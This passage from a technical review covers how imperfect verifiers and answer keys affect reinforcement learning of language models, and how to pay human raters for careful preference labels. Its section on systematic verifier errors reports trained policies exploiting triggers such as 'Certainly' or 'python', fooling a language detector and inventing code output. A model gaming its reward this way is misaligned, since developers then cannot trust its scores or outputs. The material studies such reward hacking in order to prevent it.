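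Whether to prefer the disputed answer depends on the probability that the eight models are right. The answer is worth 2 if they are right and −2 if the other two are, so it beats the alternative worth 0 whenever that probability is above 50%. Counting each model equally puts it at 80%, but it could be much lower for answers that training has selected for their high scores. A developer can check by having careful raters judge 100 disputed answers from a policy trained on the mean reward. If the majority of models is right on 75 of them, the mean was a good choice. If it is right on only 35, the result supports a more pessimistic rule, and the new labels can also be used to improve the reward model.

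## Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can set the reward without a learned model. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run code on a set of tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this section, "reward" means the training score, which is usually 1 if the verifier accepts an answer and 0 if not.

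Rewards based on answer keys and checkers are estimates of true quality, because the key may be wrong or the checker may misjudge an answer. A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as a program with a bug that the tests don't catch.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. One audit searched for wrong solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and found them for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Language models used as verifiers also tend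 to accept wrong answers, and some approve responses that contain no solution. One such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

### Reward within a group of attempts

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

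$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. With a perfect verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The table shows what happens when the verifier makes a single error:

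| Group of eight attempts | Number rewarded | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, no error | 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct, one wrong attempt accepted | 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two correct, one of them rejected | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| None correct, one wrong attempt accepted | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| All correct, one rejected | 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

One error changes all eight advantages. In the second row, the accepted wrong attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29, and the advantage of each of the two correct attempts falls by a quarter to the same value. In the third row, the rejected correct attempt falls from 1.73 to −0.38.

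Without errors, the groups in the last two rows would have no effect on training, since all eight attempts would have the same reward and an advantage of 0. A single wrong reward makes these groups push the policy strongly in the wrong direction. Errors can therefore do a lot of damage on problems that the policy always fails or always solves.

### How errors scale the learning signal

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and let $b$ be the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$. If a share $p$ of attempts is wrong, the mean reward is $(1-p)(1-b)+pa$. Subtracting the mean leaves

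$$\text{correct: } p\,(1-a-b), \qquad \text{wrong: } -(1-p)\,(1-a-b)$$

With a perfect verifier, these would be $p$ and $-(1-p)$. The errors therefore multiply the learning signal by

$$J = 1-a-b$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. If both error rates equal ε, $J$ is 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink the majority's lead in preference data. On MATH-500, $J$ is 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the language model.

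GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which itself depends on the errors. In Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, this gives an equation for how the share of wrong attempts changes during training. In its simplest form, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls toward 0 however noisy the verifier is. If $J$ is 0, $p$ stays where it is, and if $J$ is negative, the policy unlearns what it knew. Rad and colleagues conclude that a verifier with a positive $J$ affects how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up.

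They tested this on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight attempts and flipping test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
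|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly large for a $J$ so close to 0. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write answers that exceed the length limit. The software gives those answers a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

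False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas for that stage imply that false negatives do more harm. The division by σ explains the result better. When the policy fails 87% of the time, σ is 0.19 if all the verifier's errors are false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives, so the push toward correct answers is 2.3 times as strong with false negatives. Once the policy fails only 10% of the time, σ is 0.44 with false negatives and 0.17 with false positives, so false negatives do more harm.

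The experiment doesn't show whether noise changes only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended. They also trained without a KL penalty, and with one, noise can lower the final accuracy too. Under the standard objective, which includes the penalty, a policy that starts out correct 40% of the time ends at 83% with a perfect verifier and a β of 0.5. If $J$ is 0.5, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers is halved and the policy ends at 64%, however long it trains. A smaller β narrows this difference.

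### Corrections for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it can adjust the rewards, much as robust DPO adjusts for flipped preference labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the observed reward, $\tilde r$, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

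If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, a correct answer then gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong one gets 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. The method requires both error rates. It also divides by $J$, so the rewards become very noisy when the verifier is poor.

The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate. It gives each attempt a weight of

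$$w = \tilde r - (1-b)$$

In the example, accepted answers get a reward of 0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. Correct answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average −0.7, which is −$J$. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct answers gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

To estimate $b$ during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the model finds 5 correct answers in a sample of 40 rejected ones. This implies about 50 false negatives among the 400, so $b$ is 50/650, or 7.7%, if all the accepted answers are correct.

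Both corrections only shift or rescale the reward, so GRPO's standardization would cancel them. A group with rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 has the same advantages as one with rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip standardization and train on the corrected values directly. This makes it hard to know what the corrections contribute. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the update, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant matters only through practical details, such as small batches and limits on the size of updates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

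The corrections helped more in a simulation than with a real checker. With real errors from a rule-based checker, the forward correction and its second judgments raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models. In the simulation, the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in some formats and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate was 20%. A model that scored 20.3% before training fell to 17.6% without a correction, even though $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The simulation broke the corrections' assumption that error rates are the same for every answer, so some of this gain may come from skipping the standardization.

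### The dispute over wrong labels

Some earlier studies suggested that RLVR hardly needs accurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. This fits the theory, since $J$ is still positive at 0.2. So does the model's failure to learn anything with 50% flipped, where $J$ is 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was 0.4, so tolerance for noise also depends on the model.

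A result from Shao and colleagues is harder to explain. They trained a model with answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what the same model reached with correct keys.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a sample of 20 answer keys taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked wrong. Eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and the checking software sometimes failed to recognize an equivalent form.

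Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong keys with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalents that the software missed. They removed the 16.4% of keys judged correct and kept 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the final judgments found no mistakes, which puts the error rate below about 3%. But if only 16.4% of the original keys were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample had unusually many correct keys by chance, or some correct keys remain.

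Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong keys. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. The average loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

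The formula for $J$ helps explain why wrong keys differ from random flips. If a question has a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so $b$ is 1 and $J$ is −$a$, where $a$ is the share of wrong answers that match the key. If 30% of a dataset's keys are wrong, $J$ can still be positive on average, but the verifier never rewards the right answer on those questions. If the key matches the policy's most common mistake, $a$ is high and training reinforces the mistake. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy received 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones.

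Using random numbers as answer keys did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8% below the untrained model's. This may be because a policy can match a random number only by guessing. When one attempt in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of 3.87, so training strongly reinforces the guess.

When half the answer keys were wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO still ended 3.1 to 7.3% below GRPO with correct keys. One was the forward correction, which fell short even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates, because it can't restore information that a wrong key never provided.

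Zhu and Kang also studied natural mistakes in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They sampled 600 examples, had one person correct each query and a second check the correction, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters had 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Earlier researchers had corrected the test questions, so mistakes in the test don't explain the gap. The result comes from only 600 training examples, so it may not predict the loss in accuracy with a larger dataset.

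### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues offer an explanation for much of the conflict. In their experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning, because the policy can't cause or avoid them. When errors are systematic, the policy can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers them.

They tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program always knows the right answer. They then built specific errors into the verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step, using a variant of GRPO. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 further problems:

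| Error built into the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
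| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False negatives did relatively little harm, even when they were systematic, because the policy can learn to avoid what triggers them. In one extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating words, and both still improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, the policy soon earned a reward on almost every attempt. By then $a$ was nearly 1 and $J$ nearly 0. A group in which every attempt earns a reward provides no signal, so learning plateaued.

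The two trigger words had very different effects because each led to a different pattern of behavior. Policies that learned to produce "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic, while those that learned to produce "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

To predict which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the answers that contain it. In the first example of eight attempts, suppose a phrase appears in one correct and two wrong attempts. Its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3, or 0.19, so the phrase is a weak sign of a good answer. They then trained OLMo with many different three-word phrases as triggers:

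| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tend to accompany correct answers led to plateaus. Of the two that tend to accompany wrong answers, the more common one caused collapse, while the rarer one faded before the policy could learn to exploit it. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, so a developer would also need to know how often the policy already produces the trigger.

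A verifier's initial error rate doesn't reliably predict how well training goes. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, it accepted fewer wrong answers but the policies did worse, probably because they learned to miss in that direction. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

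The pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but the task was simple and the researchers chose the errors. In at least one case, random errors did more than delay learning. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers than when the verifier was perfect. A longer run might have closed that gap, but developers also have limited training budgets.

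Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. The policies usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted every answer and only the perfect one provided a learning signal.

### Evidence from more studies and real tests

Gupta and Joshi apply the same distinction to their 58 studies and find that it resolves most of the apparent contradictions. Lv and colleagues used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used wrong keys that matched the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi class these keys as systematic errors that the policy can't exploit, which is debatable because the policy earned extra reward from them. But each key rewards a different mistake, so no single trick works on every question. This may be why accuracy fell gradually instead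 of collapsing.

Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors can lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues used both in one study, where random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their study also omitted the usual limit on the size of updates. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy with random flips by about 6 points, so the setup accounts for some of the loss.

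Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, although $J$ is 0 for a random reward. The gains mostly disappeared on newer problems and in other model families. The model may have seen the test during its original training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another possible explanation is that limits on the size of updates favor behaviors the model already has. Whatever the cause, results from this model on older tests are weak evidence that a policy can learn from bad rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

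Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers introduced. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead tested errors that already existed in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three original tests, which let many wrong programs through, and a separate project has added about 105 more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding it for passing either the original tests or the extra ones, with five random seeds for each reward. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses, setting them before the relevant data existed.

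The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policies they trained were hardly worse. On new tasks scored by the extra tests, these policies were 0.20 points behind, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded answers that had failed the extra tests and confirmed real bugs in 47.6% of them, so the gap wasn't small because the rewarded programs were actually correct. Some of the others failed only because of quirks in the extra tests.

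False positives were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes and didn't teach the policy to exploit the tests. This fits the account of Egashira and colleagues, because a bug that passes the tests for one task gets no reward on the next. Two other small models showed similar results. However, the study covers only short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable policy might find a trick that works on many tasks.

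Before training, developers can look for tests that accept wrong solutions. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed extra ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives rewarded during training. The audit helps predict where a policy will collect undeserved rewards, but not how much harm those rewards will do.

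Checking a verifier once before training may not be enough, because its errors can change as the policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. The only remedy they found to work for wrong answer keys was checking the keys again.

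## Paying raters and data contributors when quality is uncertain

Rechecking answer keys and comparing answers both require people, and how a company pays them affects how carefully they work. In this section, "reward" means the fee paid for a rater's labels or a contributor's data.

A rater paid a flat fee to label 1,000 preference pairs a week earns the same whether they read the answers or click at random, and reading takes more effort. The company sees the labels but not the effort, a problem economists call moral hazard. It has to tie pay to a signal of quality, such as the share of gold questions (those with known answers) the rater gets right, and any such signal depends partly on luck.

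### Incentives and risk

Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, published in 1979, holds that a worker's pay should depend on a signal if, and only if, it adds information about the worker's effort beyond what other signals provide. Suppose a rater answers 80% of gold questions correctly. Other raters' scores on the same questions show how hard the questions were, though by themselves they reveal nothing about this rater's effort. If the others averaged 70%, this rater probably worked harder than if they averaged 95%, so this rater's pay should also depend on the others' scores.

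The order of a rater's right and wrong answers, by contrast, adds no information about their attentiveness if it was constant. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who compared ways of checking raters, prove a version of this for expert review, showing that the average rate of agreement with the expert contains all the information about attentiveness in the record of agreements. They also argue against paying raters by the performance of the finished model, because that result arrives late and reflects labels from many other people and from AI systems.

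The principle does not determine how strongly pay should respond to a signal. Tying pay more strongly to the signal gives raters more reason to be careful but makes their income less predictable. Most people would rather have $400 for certain than an even chance of $300 or $500, so the company has to pay raters more on average to accept the risk.

Suppose a rater could earn $400 a week in an undemanding job, and working with attentiveness η takes effort that they value at 50η² dollars. If the company wants an η of 0.8, the effort costs the rater $32, so pay has to average at least $432. The company checks 25 labels a week with obvious gold questions. On average, the rater passes a share (1 + η)/2 of them, which is 90% at an η of 0.8. The company offers $288 plus $160 times the share passed. At an η of 0.8, one more percentage point of attentiveness raises expected pay by $0.80 and costs $0.80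 in effort, so the rater has no reason to change.

Luck gives the rater's weekly pay a standard deviation of $9.60. With a much weaker check, whose informativeness is 0.36 instead of 1, the company would have to replace the $160 with $444 to give the same incentive, and the standard deviation would rise to $43. In general, the variance of pay under such a contract is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{pay}) = \frac{c'(\eta)^2}{n\,\mathcal{I}}, \qquad \mathcal{I} = \frac{k^2}{1-k^2\eta^2}$$

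where $c'(\eta)$ is the cost of slightly more attention, $n$ is the number of checks, and $k$ is their informativeness. $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about η. It is 2.78 for the good check and 0.14 for the weak one. If the rater values an uncertain income at its average minus 0.005 times its variance, the company has to pay an extra $0.46 a week with the good check and $9.06 with the weak one. At the higher price, it may do better to settle for less attention.

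Raters who don't mind risk would need no such compensation. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a single check would then be enough, because only average pay would matter. In the example, the rater would get either $448 or $288 a week depending on one gold question, and few people would accept that.

### A bonus above a threshold or pay in proportion

Companies often pay a fixed bonus for passing a test instead of paying in proportion to the score. In the example, the bonus has to exceed $32. Otherwise the rater does better by giving the work no attention and forgoing the bonus. The table compares a $40 bonus with linear pay, which rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. Both contracts lead the rater to choose an η of 0.8. The bonus figures use a bell-curve approximation.

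| Checks per week | Passes needed for the bonus | Chance of missing the bonus | Extra pay for risk with the bonus | Extra pay for risk with linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 16% | $1.06 | $0.46 |
| 100 | 85 | 6% | $0.46 | $0.12 |
| 400 | 348 | 3% | $0.20 | $0.03 |

Going from 25 to 400 checks cuts the cost of risk by a factor of 16 with linear pay but only about 5 with the bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the company's outcome with the ideal case, in which it could observe attentiveness directly. They prove that, for a fixed way of checking, the gap after $n$ checks shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with linear pay and $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with the best bonus. They also prove that no contract, however complicated, can improve on the $1/n$ rate, though some other contract might beat linear pay by a constant factor.

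The bonus does worse because raters adjust to it. If the company ran 400 checks but still required 85%, a rater with an η of 0.8 would almost always pass, and could ease off until failure became a real risk. To prevent this, the company has to move the threshold closer to the rater's expected score as the number of checks grows. Careful raters therefore still miss the bonus through bad luck more often than one would expect with that many checks.

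The answer changes if raters have only a few levels of effort to choose from. Liu, Wang and colleagues build on work by Frick and colleagues, who showed that with finitely many levels a bonus is optimal and the gap shrinks exponentially. Suppose a rater can choose only an η of 0.5 or 0.8, and so passes 75% or 90% of checks. The company can then set the threshold halfway between those rates. With 100 checks, the careful rater misses the bonus 0.6% of the time and the careless one gets it 4% of the time. With 400 checks, these figures fall to less than one in a million and 0.03%. The careful rater can't ease off slightly, because there is no level just below 0.8. However, the best available level may be some way from the ideal one, and more checks can't remove the resulting loss.

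Liu, Wang and colleagues consider it more natural to model a rater's effort as continuous than as a choice between two levels. That seems right for how closely someone reads, but deciding whether to read the answers or have a chatbot choose is closer to a two-level choice. A bonus might cheaply deter raters from using a chatbot this way.

Their results also assume that the company knows the rater's cost of effort. If that cost is twice what the company thinks, and the rater has no better job to go to, the rater's η falls from 0.8 to 0.4 under the linear contract. Under the bonus it falls to 0, because the effort needed to earn the $40 would now cost the rater about $60. Linear pay is therefore safer when raters differ in ways the company can't see.

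### Contracts with gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result for bonuses to checks with more than two outcomes. The company estimates a rater's commitment by maximum likelihood, choosing the level that makes the observed answers most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The method also covers raters who write example answers of varying quality. When the bonus is set so that raters choose the ideal effort, the variance in who receives it still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$.

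Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The questions should have clear answers, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question is weak evidence of carelessness. They should also look like the rest of the work, because raters who could recognize them could be careful only on those. To find such questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues have a reward model score the pairs and keep those on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. But the reward model and the raters may share a bias, and the company would then pay raters for having it. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts could screen the selected questions, which might catch some of these cases.

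They recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, and cite earlier work showing that raters can attack a system with too few. For instance, raters who share a list of gold questions could answer those carefully and click through the rest.

In an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, 90 people rated preference pairs. Some of the gold questions were ordinary pairs with clear answers. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", as many surveys do. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared people who got every gold question right with people who missed at least one. The accuracy gap between these groups on the remaining pairs was larger with the ordinary-looking gold questions, so those questions identified careful raters better. The experiment compared kinds of gold question rather than levels of pay, so it doesn't show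 that a bonus makes people more careful.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

When the company has no known answers, it can use peer prediction, which pays raters by comparing their reports with one another. Simply paying them to agree would fail, because raters who always chose the left-hand answer would agree every time without reading anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. In the simplest version, the payment for a task is

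$$R = \mathbf{1}[x_1 = x'_1] - \mathbf{1}[x_2 = x'_3]$$

where $x$ stands for the rater's reports, $x'$ for those of a randomly chosen peer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Both raters judge task 1, but only the first judges task 2 and only the peer judges task 3.

If two raters each label answers as good or bad with 80% accuracy, and half of the answers are good, both are right on a shared task 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Across different tasks they agree 50% of the time, because each says "good" half the time regardless of the other. Each rater's expected reward is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. A rater who always says "good" gets 0 on average, since they match the peer equally often on the shared task and across different ones. Tossing a coin also earns 0 on average, and reversing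 every judgment while the peer is honest earns −0.18.

If the raters' accuracies are $p$ and $q$ and a share $h$ of the answers is good, the expected payment is

$$2\,(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h)$$

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's closed form for equally accurate raters omits the factor of 2 and would give 0.09 here, but their definition of the payment gives 0.18.) In practice, a rater's income depends on their peers' accuracy. A rater with 90% accuracy expects 0.32 per task when paired with an equally accurate rater, but only 0.08 when paired with one whose accuracy is 60%. The incentive also nearly disappears when almost all the correct answers are the same. If 98% of answers are safe, two raters with 80% accuracy each expect only 0.014 per task. To cover 5 cents' worth of effort per label, the company would have to multiply the payment by about $3.50, compared with 28 cents if safe and unsafe answers were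 equally common.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting truthfully is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, even if raters differ in ability. Raters earn the same if they all reverse their labels, because they still agree on the same tasks. That equilibrium disappears if each task has some chance, however small, of including a trusted rater who reports truthfully.

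Their rule assumes that all tasks are alike before anyone looks at them, but comparisons often aren't. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, a third will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this pattern. A rater who compares A with B gets a bonus of 2 for matching a peer who compares C with B, and a penalty of 2 for matching a peer who compares C with A. Two raters match if both choose the first-named answer or both choose the second-named one.

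A rater's preference for A over B is a sign that A is good and B is poor, so other raters are more likely to prefer C to B than to prefer C to A. For example, suppose the three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 under the Bradley–Terry model, in an unknown order. If the rater prefers A to B, the first peer chooses C over B 58% of the time, and the second peer chooses C over A 42% of the time. An honest report then earns an average of 2 × (0.58 − 0.42), or about 0.33, and a reversed report loses the same amount. If everyone always chooses the first-named answer, the bonus and the penalty cancel.

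Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, but the company needs comparisons among at least three answers to the same prompt. Adding the missing comparisons can make a dataset up to six times as large. InstructGPT's raters produced such comparisons by ranking four to nine answers at a time, but a dataset with one pair per prompt has none.

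### Honest answers that few people share

Both rules pay people for fitting in with their peers, which can penalize a careful rater whose opinion is rare. Bayesian truth serum avoids this by also asking raters to predict how others will answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predict. The score for an answer is

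$$\log \frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

and a second score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Imagine a survey that asks whether chatbots should give detailed or short answers. People who want detail predict that 35% of respondents will agree with them, while people who want short answers predict that only 20% will want detail. Someone who wants detail believes that the true share is 35% but knows that most people will predict less, so they expect the geometric mean to be about 24%. Their expected score for answering "detailed" is log(0.35/0.24), or 0.36. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

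| Respondent's real opinion | Expected score for "detailed" | Expected score for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Short | −0.11 | 0.04 |

Both kinds of respondent do best by telling the truth, even those who know they are in the minority. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out that the theory also assumes everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, and that people with the same opinion make the same prediction. They doubt that real respondents meet these conditions. As with the other rules, honesty is only one of several equilibria.

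Cost is the main obstacle to using the serum for preference data. Its guarantee requires many people to answer the same question, but most preference pairs get only a few labels. Every rater also has to make a prediction, not just a choice. The serum would be better suited to a few general questions about what people want from a chatbot than to 100,000 separate pairs.

### Collusion and shared errors

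Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know who their peers are and so can't collude. But raters can coordinate without communicating if they all use the same shortcut. Suppose everyone picks the longer answer, and the company shows the two answers in random order. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, raters' answers then always match on a shared pair and match half the time on different pairs, so each rater earns 0.50 per task. Careful raters with 80% accuracy earn 0.18. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, in the example with three answers, raters earn 0.67 by using the shortcut and 0.33 by judging carefully.

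The proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the task. Comparing the lengths of two answers takes almost no effort and gives every rater the same information. Honesty remains an equilibrium, but raters who all judge by length earn more than they would by being honest, so they have no reason to stop.

Using trusted raters occasionally wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Suppose the longer answer is better 60% of the time and the trusted raters are 80% accurate. Trusted raters must then serve as the peer on at least 79% of tasks for a careful rater to do better than one who uses the shortcut, even if we ignore the effort of rating carefully. A company with that many trusted raters could use their labels directly. Gold questions on which the shortcut fails would be cheaper, but the company would have to anticipate each shortcut.

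Shared mistakes cause a similar problem even without a shortcut. On difficult questions, an expert might be right 90% of the time while the other raters, misled by a popular myth, are right only 30% of the time. If "good" and "bad" are each the correct answer half the time, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays the expert −0.16 per question for honest work. An expert who noticed this could earn more by repeating the myth, and the model would then learn the error even from experts' ratings.

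Chen and colleagues acknowledge that divided tastes cause a related problem. In their example, some phone buyers want the newest features and others want stability and a low price. A buyer who wants the newest features may earn more by lying if their payment depends on two buyers who want stability and a low price. If the first buyer's tastes were the exact opposite of the other two buyers' tastes, an honest comparison would earn −0.33 in the example above.

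They tested the rule on real data, using existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people selected to have similar backgrounds. They calculated what each person would have earned on average over 100 random comparisons. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half when everyone's answers were random. Replacing only one person's answers with random ones also lowered that person's payment. The rule therefore favors honesty on average, but up to a quarter of the people would have earned nothing or lost money for honest answers about a harmless subject. Adding a constant to every payment would keep them from losing money, but they would still earn less than people with ordinary tastes.

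### Whether paying for quality works

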